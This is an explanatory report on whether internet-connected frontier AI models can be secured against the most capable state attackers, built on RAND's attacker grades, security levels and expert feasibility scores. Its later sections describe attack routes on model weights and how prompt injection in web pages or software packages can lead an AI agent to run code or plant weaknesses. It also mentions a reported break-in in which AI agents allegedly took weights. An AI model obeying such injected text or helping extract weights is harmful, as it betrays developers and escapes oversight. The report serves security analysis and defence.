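# Can AI models connected to the internet be protected from the most capable state attackers?

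## What is claimed, and what the terms mean

A frontier AI model is one at least as capable as any other that existed when it was developed. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their frontier models in data centres and sell access over the internet. Anyone who copied a model would not need to buy access, and both foreign governments and criminals have reasons to try. In May 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how developers could prevent such theft. RAND concluded that protecting "models that are interacting with the internet" against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". It added that developing and installing the missing defences might take a long time, and gave five years as an example.

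RAND made two related statements in the same work. When it introduced SL5, its highest level of protection, it wrote that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A few pages later it wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". The first statement does not rule out specially built defences, and the second covers isolated systems as well as connected ones. The headline conclusion covers only connected models and names no particular method of defence. All three statements use the word "currently", so they describe the state of the art in mid-2024 and do not claim that protection is impossible in principle.

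### Weights, inference and the API

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. In SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, RAND authors Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav explained that there are often billions or even trillions of these numbers, which hold everything the model has learned from its data. RAND estimated that a frontier model's weights already took up terabytes of storage in 2024. Because weights are data, a thief can copy them without altering the original, and SecurityWeek noted that someone could steal and misuse them without the owner ever noticing.

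Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Customers usually reach the model through an API (application programming interface), an online interface that sends their text to the developer's machines, which run it through the weights and return an answer. The customer never receives the weights, but the machines need them to produce each answer, so a developer that wants to sell answers around the clock cannot keep the weights only in offline storage.

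Stealing a model pays because models are expensive to train and cheap to run. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that price, $78 million would pay to process more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words. The gap has probably not closed since then. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts investment in the most powerful models in the billions of dollars.

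The developer also loses control over a stolen copy. When a model runs behind an API, the developer can screen requests, keep records and close the accounts of people who misuse it. These safeguards don't cover a copy run elsewhere. A stolen model may still refuse dangerous requests, as it was trained to, but whoever holds the weights can train it further to weaken those refusals. According to RAND, a thief with the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) to use the model without restriction or monitoring. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them.

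### Grades of attacker and levels of protection

RAND's scheme defines "the most capable attackers" by sorting attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each grade has a security level of the same number, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop attacks of that grade. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints both sets of definitions, which the table below condenses.

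| Grade | Approximate upper scale of one operation | Starting position | Typical cases | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill, several days, $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | SL1: likely to thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely to thwart most opportunistic professional efforts |
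| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, significant access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely to thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely to thwart most standard operations by leading institutions |
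| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | State-level infrastructure, and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly thwart most such operations |

The grades apply to operations, and one country can mount operations of several grades. A top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 operations for a few targets. The 2024 conclusion therefore concerns a leading state that has put one developer's weights near the top of its list of targets. It does not mean that any interested government can take any connected model at will.

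From OC4 to OC5 the staff grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold, but the money may be the less important part of the difference. The state spends the $1 billion on the specific operation, and it may already have the tools, tapped cables and recruited informants in place. RAND similarly notes that some estimates price an attack from scratch, while for a state that already maintains such capabilities, using them once more costs much less than developing them. And if the attackers' expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, the defenders have to prepare for techniques that nobody has described to them.

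For defenders, RAND defines each security level (SL) by the operations a system would stop, then gives a benchmark list of the measures experts think are the minimum needed to stop them. The lists are cumulative. SL1 is roughly what a company gets from modern cloud services and ordinary good habits, and SL2 applies the industry's best practices without gaps. SL3 sharply reduces the attack surface (the points where an attacker can try to get in or get data out) and calls for two independent layers of defence. SL4 calls for four layers and SL5 for eight, with the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns SL3 into 262 specific controls, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a *Financial Times* report from December 2026 that places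 both companies at or just below that level.

In these definitions, a secured model is one against which most operations of a given grade would probably fail. An SL4 system will "likely" stop "most" standard operations. The SL5 definition replaces "likely" with the weaker "plausibly", so even a complete SL5 system would come with no guarantee. Nevo said in RAND's press release that security "is never perfect".

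That is a modest standard for weights that an attacker needs to steal only once. If, for illustration, a defence stops four out of five OC5 operations and four states each try once, independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The weights would more likely than not be stolen, even though the defence met the definition. RAND likewise cautions that its feasibility scores describe a single operation, and that the likelihood of at least one success rises with many attempts.

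### Two ways of interacting with the internet

A model can interact with the internet by answering requests through an API from customers the developer doesn't know, while its weights stay on the developer's machines. RAND plainly had this case in mind, since it assumed that the common uses of frontier models require high availability online, typically through an API, and that this limits how far a commercial developer can isolate them.

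A model can also act online as an agent, carrying out a task in a series of steps such as opening web pages, reading messages, running code and using other software tools. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can try to slip in instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. RAND counted this as a route to the weights only where it causes code to run, and gave the example of MathGPT, an application that used the model GPT-3 to turn users' questions into computer code. An attacker worded requests so that the resulting code exposed the application's internal settings. The hostile text in that case came from a user, but an agent could encounter it on any page it visits.

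Developers have improved their defences against such attacks. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that prompt injection succeeded less often than before, but that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past models' safeguards about half the time. Getting past a safeguard falls far short of stealing terabytes of weights, but it does mean that a developer cannot rely on the model to refuse when an attacker tries to use it to break in.

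The two kinds of interaction can occur separately. A company might serve customers a model that has no tools, or let an in-house agent browse the web while serving no customers. The two kinds also call for different remedies. An outflow limit, a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time, slows the removal of weights through any channel it covers, but it does not stop an agent from following instructions on a hostile web page. Isolation does not fully solve that problem either, because people still carry data into isolated systems. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5, proposes a network with no outside connections and still requires staff to screen everything brought in. It acknowledges that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

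RAND's wording covers both kinds of interaction. Its 2024 reasoning was based mainly on serving customers, and agents have become more important since.

### What the claim leaves out

RAND's study covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Mimicry includes distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers until it gains some of the same abilities, without access to the original's weights. RAND excluded sabotage, attacks that only take a model offline, and misuse by paying customers. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also covers protecting models from tampering and keeping them available, so its "SL5" requires more than RAND's.

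Keeping a model's weights safe also does not guarantee that the knowledge used to train it is safe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a valuable training technique can leak in a short conversation or from a glimpse of a screen, and that such techniques have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A state that failed to get the weights might learn enough to train a similar model, though it would still need the chips and the data.

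The claim does not apply to open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download. As RAND put it, there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. Open-weight models also affect how much a thief can gain by stealing closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. If the gap stays that short, a thief who steals a closed model's weights gains mostly a head start, and a defence that holds for a year prevents much of that gain. A head start of some months could still matter a great deal to a state if the model were, for example, exceptionally good at breaking into computers.

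Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to take the weights in secret, which makes its assessment more optimistic than it might otherwise be. RAND expects protection to be significantly harder if a developer's own government is willing to use its domestic powers against the company.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether AI companies protect their connected models against OC5 operations now, whether they could do so with known methods, and whether anyone could do so at all are separate questions that may have different answers. People who cite RAND's sentence often switch between them.

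The 2024 study left little doubt that frontier models were not yet protected from OC5 attackers. It listed urgent measures against much weaker attackers, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access, and noted that frontier developers had not yet fully put them in place.

Whether known methods would be enough depends on what counts as known. RAND said that products already on the market would not be enough. It was more hopeful about engineering that would take years but no scientific breakthrough, since it kept its SL5 list free of anything that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. But the list exempts models in production use, which include the connected models at issue here, from full isolation, and RAND said that supporting them at SL5 needed more research and development.

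RAND has since changed its position, at least for a restricted kind of service. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities for running trained models and states that developers can build them today with proven technologies. Using them means accepting limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Whether connected models can be protected therefore depends a good deal on how much connection a model must have to count as connected. Protecting a facility that exchanges a few kinds of message through narrow, tightly controlled channels would not automatically show that a public API with millions of users can be protected.

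RAND took no absolute position on whether anyone could ever protect a connected model, although some of the experts it interviewed believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The question is hard to settle by testing. Testers can show that a defence withstands every attack they know of, but OC5 attackers by definition know things the public does not, and the states that employ them have little reason to report whether their attacks succeeded.

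## What security experts judged possible

Tests cannot cover the techniques that states keep secret, so RAND interviewed people who might know about them. Its 2024 conclusion about connected models comes largely from these interviews, and the value of that conclusion depends on whom RAND interviewed, what it asked and how much their answers agreed.

### How RAND gathered the judgements

RAND interviewed 32 experts, or 31 by the count in its concluding chapter. The 32 were six government security specialists, six prominent experts from the security industry, two specialists in insider threats, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, and four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. More than half of them (18 of 32) worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Nevo, who led the study, said in a podcast interview that the experts came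 from several countries and included people who worked on attack as well as defence (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

After defining the five grades of attacker, the team compiled a list of ways to steal weights. It arrived at 38 attack routes (RAND calls them attack vectors) in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
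- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- gaining access to data or networks that are hard to reach
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted employees

RAND included most routes on its list because it found evidence that someone had used them successfully against a real system. It included others if most of the experts who commented on them considered them new but likely, or if several experts testified that attackers had used them, even though no public evidence existed. RAND relied on such testimony for a few advanced techniques that some states use. Readers can't check those entries, but without them the list would have left out some of the techniques that set the strongest states apart.

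The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND showed them the tentative results, asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where experts could argue with one another. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave remarks instead of numbers. Each published score is therefore what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a strict average. There are 190 scores, one for each of the 38 routes at each of the five grades, so some may depend on the views of only a few people.

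RAND overruled its experts where evidence directly contradicted them, for instance when an expert called an attack infeasible for a grade of attacker that had already carried it out. A single known case can refute the claim that a state is incapable of an attack, but it is hard to imagine public evidence that would prove such a claim. The rule, though sensible, has therefore probably raised some scores for strong attackers and lowered few.

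### What the scores show

A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. The table shows ten of the 38 rows in RAND's assessment.

| Attack route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking people into giving access) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Existing flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
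| A large supply of zero-days (software flaws the maker does not know of or has not fixed) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a spy as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Digital access to an air-gapped network (one with no outside connection) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks (inferring secrets from power use, timing or other emissions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
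| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Deliberate backdoors in access control products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For OC5 attackers, 20 of the 38 routes score 5, another nine score 4, and none scores 1. For amateurs, 28 routes score 1 and none scores above 3.

RAND's press release used the row on machine-learning software as its example. An amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw there, and a top state more than 80 per cent. Criminal groups score 4 in the same row, as does a standard state operation, so the threat does not come only from states. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that machine-learning infrastructure is less secure than other software because companies are rushing products to market. Hardly anyone audits the built-in software of AI chips, and some widely used tools carry warnings in their documentation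 against using them where security matters.

RAND counts eight attack routes that are probably infeasible for weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) but feasible for stronger ones (OC4 or OC5). They include side-channel attacks, armed break-ins, planted job candidates and model extraction, which reconstructs a model's weights from its answers. Nine routes in RAND's table meet this definition. RAND probably left out military takeover, the only one that scores above 1 for OC5 but not for OC4. RAND warns that many companies may be overlooking these routes, because they can ignore them as long as they plan only for weaker attackers.

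The step from OC4 to OC5 matters most for the 2024 conclusion. Six attack routes score two points higher at OC5 than at OC4: reaching air-gapped networks, evading physical access controls, armed break-ins, planting job candidates, exploiting leverage over the organisation, and using access the organisation has approved. None of these is ordinary hacking over the internet. Judging by these scores, much of what makes a top-priority operation dangerous would threaten an isolated model as well as a connected one.

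RAND told its experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 protection, so their scores are not the odds of stealing a frontier model. The exception was routes that consist of overcoming a particular defence, so the score for air-gapped networks assumes that the air gap exists. An attack also counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even when further steps remained. Taking over a random employee's laptop with no useful permissions did not count.

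The same high scores can be consistent with very different odds of theft. Suppose a theft takes three steps and the attacker has an 80 per cent chance at each. The chance of completing all three is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. If the attacker can try three such sequences independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.512)³, or about 88 per cent. Defences beyond SL1 would lower both figures by an unknown amount.

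The scores also combine ability with willingness. RAND asked how likely it was that the flaw existed, that the attacker could exploit it, and that the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. Strong states surely have enough soldiers for a military takeover, so its low score probably reflects their unwillingness to attempt one.

### From scores to security levels

RAND placed each defensive measure in the lowest security level whose corresponding attackers scored above 1 on the attack route it defends against. For example, side-channel attacks score 1 for OC3 and 2 for OC4, so defences against them begin at SL4. The team then revised the lists with the experts to account for layered defences and interactions between measures. RAND says the method was not a strict formula.

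The procedure shows which attackers a measure is meant to stop, but not whether it would stop them. Showing that would require a second set of scores for the same attacks against a company that had already reached SL4 or SL5, and RAND published none. The conclusion that connected models could not be protected against OC5 therefore doesn't follow from the table. It is RAND's overall judgement, formed after long consultation, and RAND cautions that not every expert it consulted supports every conclusion.

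### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and about SL1 and SL2, the first two security levels. They disagreed over details at SL3 and more fundamentally at SL4 and SL5. According to RAND, some held that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo rejected both the view that standard industry practice is enough and the view that nothing can ever stop a determined state. Nevo said that known attacks had clearly disproved the first, and that the second "slightly overstates it", because states are known to have wanted some information and failed to get it. Between these extremes Nevo saw "huge uncertainty" about what an organisation would need, especially one that also has to get its work done. One secret that a determined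 state failed to get is enough to refute the second view. But it does little to show that a connected model could be safe, because a secret that a few people keep in a locked room is a poor comparison for weights that are used all day to serve customers.

RAND also found that the experts agreed fairly closely on digital routes, such as exploiting software flaws and using stolen passwords, but gave widely varying answers on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and hard-to-reach networks. All six of the routes that gain two points between OC4 and OC5 fall into those disputed categories, so the experts disagreed most about the abilities that, on RAND's scores, distinguish an OC5 operation from an OC4 one.

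Unlike the other digital routes, direct access to zero-days at scale drew many differing opinions. The disagreement matters because the higher security levels depend on layers of defence, and an expert who thinks top states hold large stockpiles of zero-days will expect far less from an extra layer. Nevo argued that several layers work well against an attacker who has one or two zero-days, but much less well against one who has 50 or 100. States can also build up a supply without finding every flaw themselves. According to Nevo, Chinese rules require researchers and organisations with a presence in China to report the flaws they discover to the government, which passes them on to its offensive units.

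Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Nevo supported the stricter side with a calculation. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the chief executive is 98 per cent confident that each one would not steal them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody steals them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could honestly be that confident about 50 people.

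The result depends heavily on how trustworthy each employee is assumed to be. At 99.9 per cent, the chance of a leak among 50 people falls from nearly two-thirds to about 5 per cent, but nobody can tell from an interview which figure applies to an employee. The calculation also assumes that all 50 can copy the full weights. RAND's compromise reduces the problem by letting staff work with the weights only through restricted interfaces that make copying difficult, so a larger team can use a model with less risk of theft.

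Experts had what RAND calls a "heated debate" about outflow limits, which cap the amount of data leaving a system. Some considered them incredibly useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate use, while others said they would not work and would severely harm it. Since the experts disagreed about both the security benefit and the harm to legitimate use, they probably had different systems in mind or different ideas of how much traffic a service needs, and experiments can settle more of this than interviews can.

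The experts disagreed less about confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine during processing. Many independently recommended it as the next step, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production use. The experts also agreed that insiders are a serious danger. The only thing most of them agreed on about AI-specific attacks was that nobody knew how feasible these were.

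RAND's later study of algorithmic insights may help explain some of these splits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in connection with a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, half of them in person. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity questioned whether measures such as soundproofing and rooms shielded against stray signals were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential. The intelligence veterans may know of attacks that the others have never seen, or they may simply be used to working in such rooms, and the study doesn't show which.

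The people who stressed the need for strong security and those who stressed its expense and disruption generally did not deny each other's point. They disagreed about whether particular secrets were worth protecting at that price. If the same was true of the weights study, some of the disagreement it recorded at the top levels was about what a company should be willing to give up rather than what engineers can achieve.

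### Judgements from outside RAND's study

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, is the most hopeful of the pessimists. In the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish guessed that most companies stood between SL2 and SL3, and expected that states had already stolen some weights or other crucial secrets. Ladish still called the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety, because it requires no new fundamental science. Others have already worked out how to write secure code or build secure hardware for each part of the system. Some engineering remains, such as adapting security chips to model weights, and Ladish repeated RAND's suggestion that this might take five years.

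His doubts were about incentives. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, so a company that paid for it would fall behind competitors that did not. He also thought governments would have to take part, because a company might otherwise have no good way to find out whether its system met SL5. Companies normally test their defences by hiring people to break in, but these testers are weaker than the best state attackers and can't legally plant spies or compromise suppliers.

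*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It finds that AI data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. Yet it calls model weights "uniquely defensible" compared with ideas and algorithms, because of their size. Nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and moving so much data out unnoticed is harder than moving a small file. This is a reason to think the defender has an advantage, but it doesn't show that the advantage is large enough to stop an OC5 operation.

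In an online debate about AI security, one participant took SL5 to mean that a state would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years, even if the theft was one of its three highest-priority cyberattacks that year. A critic with experience of formal security work replied that nobody could reasonably expect to protect a file in use for that long. The critic thought that RAND's measures don't address standard espionage techniques, and that companies would in any case refuse the isolation and supply-chain controls and adopt weak substitutes. The critic preferred to prepare for the consequences of theft.

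A company's refusal to adopt a measure doesn't show whether the measure would work. The objection about a file in use is more fundamental, because inference requires the weights to be loaded and working, and spending more money can't change that. But even if the critic is right about 80 to 90 per cent over two years, RAND's SL5 might still be achievable, because its definition is less demanding.

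*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about rapid AI progress, redefined SL5 for weights as a 95 per cent chance of withstanding an OC5 attempt to steal them in under two months. This may be looser than the two-year standard. If an attacker could make an independent attempt every two months, the weights would have about a 54 per cent chance (0.95¹²) of surviving two years. People who agree on whether SL5 is possible may therefore have quite different systems in mind.

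Dean also reported anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. There was strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, which Dean read as a sign that companies were far from able to keep states out. Respondents also agreed that a company would probably need government help to reach SL5, and there was some agreement that this would take top-priority assistance and more than six months. In Dean's scenario, China steals a leading American model in early 2027, and the United States then takes about a year to get from SL3 to SL5 with the help of AI systems that are better than humans at security.

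As part of that forecast, Dean expected the leading American companies to reach SL3 for their weights in 2026. In December 2026, the *Financial Times* placed OpenAI and Anthropic close to that level. This supports Dean's judgment of how fast companies improve, but SL3 is two levels below the level in dispute.

Most other recent judgements concern present weaknesses. Participants in expert panels reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) worried that many AI companies still had security closer to that of academic institutions or start-ups, despite the growing strategic value of their weights. Public forecasting has added little so far. On the forecasting site Metaculus, fourteen forecasters put the chance at 7 per cent that anyone would confirm before 2027 that AI agents had taken OpenAI weights during the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The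 question concerned AI agents, not states, and it required public confirmation, which a competent spy service would try to prevent.

### Secret evidence and shared sources

These sources overlap, and their agreement partly reflects RAND's influence. RAND's 32 experts, the 20 in its later study and the 21 consulted by IAPS may include some of the same people, so they can't be counted as 73 separate specialists. Asher Brass-Gershovich is an author of both the IAPS study and RAND's study of algorithmic insights, and Nevo is an author of both RAND studies. Ladish said that conversations with Nevo and Lahav had influenced his thinking a lot, and his talk drew on an interim version of RAND's work. Dean took the grades of attacker from RAND.

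Experts also get little feedback on their judgments about OC5 operations, where it would be most useful. They could be badly wrong for an entire career without finding out. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that experts can be very confident about OC1 and OC2 because they see tens of thousands of such attacks every year. They can make a prediction, watch what happens and correct themselves. There are few OC5 operations to learn from, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

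Because of this secrecy, RAND concludes that its estimates may well be too low, and there is some historical support for this. Researchers publicly discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking encryption, in the late 1980s. IBM later revealed that it had known of the method since about the mid-1970s and had discussed it with the US National Security Agency. So a panel of outside experts in 1980 would have rated many encryption systems as safer than they were.

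However, secrecy also hides failed attacks, and companies may never notice the attempts they defeat. An official who knows of ten successful operations can confirm that such attacks are possible, but cannot say how often they succeed without also knowing how many failed and against what defences. The experts' testimony is therefore much stronger evidence that top states have remarkable abilities than that no affordable defence could stop them.

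The scores are also limited by their age. They date from 2024, and RAND described them as estimates of what was feasible at the time. It marked seven of the 38 routes as likely to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI. AI systems have since become much better at finding flaws in software and at writing code, which could help attackers or defenders.

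Some of the disputes do not depend on secret knowledge. An outside researcher can measure how long a limit on outgoing data would delay the theft of a model of a given size and how much it would hamper paying customers, but can't find out how many zero-days a foreign intelligence service holds.

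## Why a model that serves the internet is harder to protect than an isolated one

A customer's request has to get from the public internet to the chips that hold the model's weights, and the answer has to get back. Attackers can try the same route. The leading AI companies publish little about their serving systems, but open-source serving software shows what the route generally looks like and where it is weak.

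### The path of one request

The request first reaches a gateway, the part of the system that faces the internet. *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* (2025) describes a gateway that checks the customer's API key, looks up which machines are running the requested model and forwards the request to one of them. A gateway has to process messages before it knows who sent them, so anyone online can try to exploit a flaw in the code that does this. Even software that many experts examine has such flaws. According to RAND, people reported 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet connections.

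Scheduling software then chooses a machine. In llm-d, an open-source system for serving language models, the gateway holds the request while a program called the endpoint picker compares the available servers. It considers how busy they are, how urgent the request is and which of them still have useful results from earlier text in memory. *How llm-d routes model inference traffic on Amazon EKS* (Griffith, 2026) describes this process for a request on Amazon's cloud. The endpoint picker doesn't need the weights, but an attacker who took it over would learn where copies of the model were running and could steer requests towards one of them.

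The inference software on the chosen machine groups the request with other customers' requests and sends instructions to the chips. This software is large. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, counted 146,000 lines of code in vLLM, a popular open-source inference program, and 2.4 million in PyTorch, a machine-learning library that such programs use. They also counted 31 publicly catalogued security flaws in vLLM and 18 in PyTorch, compared with 439 in TensorFlow, a somewhat smaller rival of PyTorch. These counts probably depend as much on how hard people have looked for flaws as on how safe each program is.

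To show what one such flaw can do, Shi and colleagues used a known weakness in older versions of vLLM that let an outsider run code on the server. They changed how vLLM assigned the chips' memory, then had two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduce themselves at the same time. Both received a greeting addressed to Alice. The chips ran only ordinary operations, so security tools that look for unusual code on the chips would have found nothing.

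An attacker may not need to break in first. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sends an inference program many overlapping, valid requests and varies their timing. The researchers ran it for eight hours on each of two such programs, vLLM and SGLang, using a small model. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities, and the programs' developers confirmed ten of them. In one case, a value from one customer's request appeared in another customer's answer. In a second case, a single kind of request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for their first word, then stalled their requests completely.

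This shows that someone with only a customer account can interfere with the software that controls the chips, though none of it is theft of weights. The leading companies' own software may be more secure than these open-source programs, but fewer outsiders have examined it.

The weights have to be in usable form on the chips themselves. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the inference software loads them into the chips' memory when the service starts and leaves them there unencrypted, because every answer requires reading them again. For speed, the software stores them in large, continuous blocks in a predictable order, so someone who captured the raw contents of that memory could work out the model's structure without the software's index. The paper considers three places from which an attacker might capture them: another computer on the same network, another customer's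 chip on the same high-speed links, and a device attached to the server. On the chips it discusses, even confidential computing restricts access to this memory without encrypting its contents.

The answer then travels back through the gateway to the customer. Every answer contains a little information about the weights that produced it, and researchers have recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could recover a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. The system also sends out answers all day, so an attacker who is already inside could hide stolen data in that traffic.

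An air gap would not help equally at every step.

| Step | What an air gap removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Messages from strangers on the internet | Staff logins, which an intruder on site could use |
| Scheduling software | Remote control by someone outside | Flaws that staff or carried-in code can trigger |
| Inference software | Customers' requests as a way of triggering flaws | The same code with the same flaws |
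| Chips | Attacks across networks shared with other organisations | Readable weights in memory, and anyone who can touch the machine |
| Answer | A permanent outgoing connection to the internet | Whatever staff can carry out |

Isolation helps mostly by making it much harder for an attacker to send instructions to hostile code inside the system and to get the weights out. Hostile code that gets in can read the weights just as easily as it could on a connected system.

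### What else a connected service needs

A popular service runs on many machines, often in several data centres. During training, a developer can keep the weights in a few tightly managed places. Jain and colleagues point out that, to serve customers, the developer copies the finished model to rented machines in other companies' buildings and leaves it there for long periods. Every full copy is as useful to a thief as the original, so an attacker can look for the one with the weakest protection. RAND treats badly guarded extra copies as a separate attack route, and in its list for SL3 it limits the number of people who can make new copies to 20.

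The software also changes constantly. Shi and colleagues counted 7,500 changes to vLLM in a year, or about 20 a day. Delaying updates leaves known flaws open to anyone online, but installing them at once means running code that few people have checked. RAND's SL3 list calls for critical fixes on production systems within seven days, but SL4 also calls for a thorough security review of every application. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail that review because they depend on so much other code. An isolated system needs updates too, but its operators can take longer over them because outsiders can't reach most of the flaws directly.

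Customers also expect the service to work at any hour. At SL5, security rules must hold even when the system is down, so engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair an urgent fault. This restriction is easier to accept for a research cluster than for a product that businesses rely on. RAND describes how attackers might deliberately disrupt an important service, expecting staff to bypass some defences in the rush to restore it.

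Only part of the risk from outside suppliers comes from connecting a model to the internet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns about management networks, which operators use to start, update and repair machines remotely, because an intruder there could spread across a whole cluster. It also notes that few companies make the specialised hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security. But its analysis concerns training centres with a single owner and a single user, so these weaknesses exist before a model has any customers. Serving a model from rented data centres adds risk from the landlord, its staff and possibly other tenants.

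Finally, the engineers who keep the service running use computers that are online. In one of RAND's examples, attackers got into the password company LastPass through a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix for it was released. Removing the public API would not solve this problem if staff could still reach the weights from their laptops, so a model counts as isolated only if the office network can't reach it either.

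### When the model reads hostile text

An attacker can plant instructions in any web page, email or file that an agent may open, without an account or any contact with the developer. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. If it succeeds, the agent follows the attacker's instructions with whatever permissions it already has.

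Those permissions largely determine whether the weights are at risk. An agent that books flights for a customer would normally have no access to the files that contain its own weights. An AI company's in-house agent may be much closer to those files, for instance if it writes code for the serving system and can read internal documents. Hostile text in a software package could lead such an agent to add a weakness that an attacker uses later. Hostile text can also cause harm more directly, through the software around a model. RAND cites a flaw that NVIDIA's security testers found in LangChain, a common toolkit for building applications on language models. The flaw allowed injected text to make the application run code.

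Defences have improved, but nobody has a dependable one. The *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each had about a 7 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.5^(1/10)). A rate that might be tolerable for a single message is a bigger risk for an agent that reads thousands of pages, because an attacker gets many more than ten chances.

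By March 2026, little had changed for the most demanding uses. Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's screening is inadequate and leave open whether hostile content from sophisticated attackers can ever be reliably detected. They say companies should hold all outside data in a separate area until automated tools and human reviewers have checked it, and should fund research into better detection. They worry about training data as well as instructions to agents, because hostile material can affect a model during training and show its effects only later. Human review may be workable for a batch of training data, but it is hard to combine with an agent that browses the live web, since someone would have to approve each page before the agent saw it.

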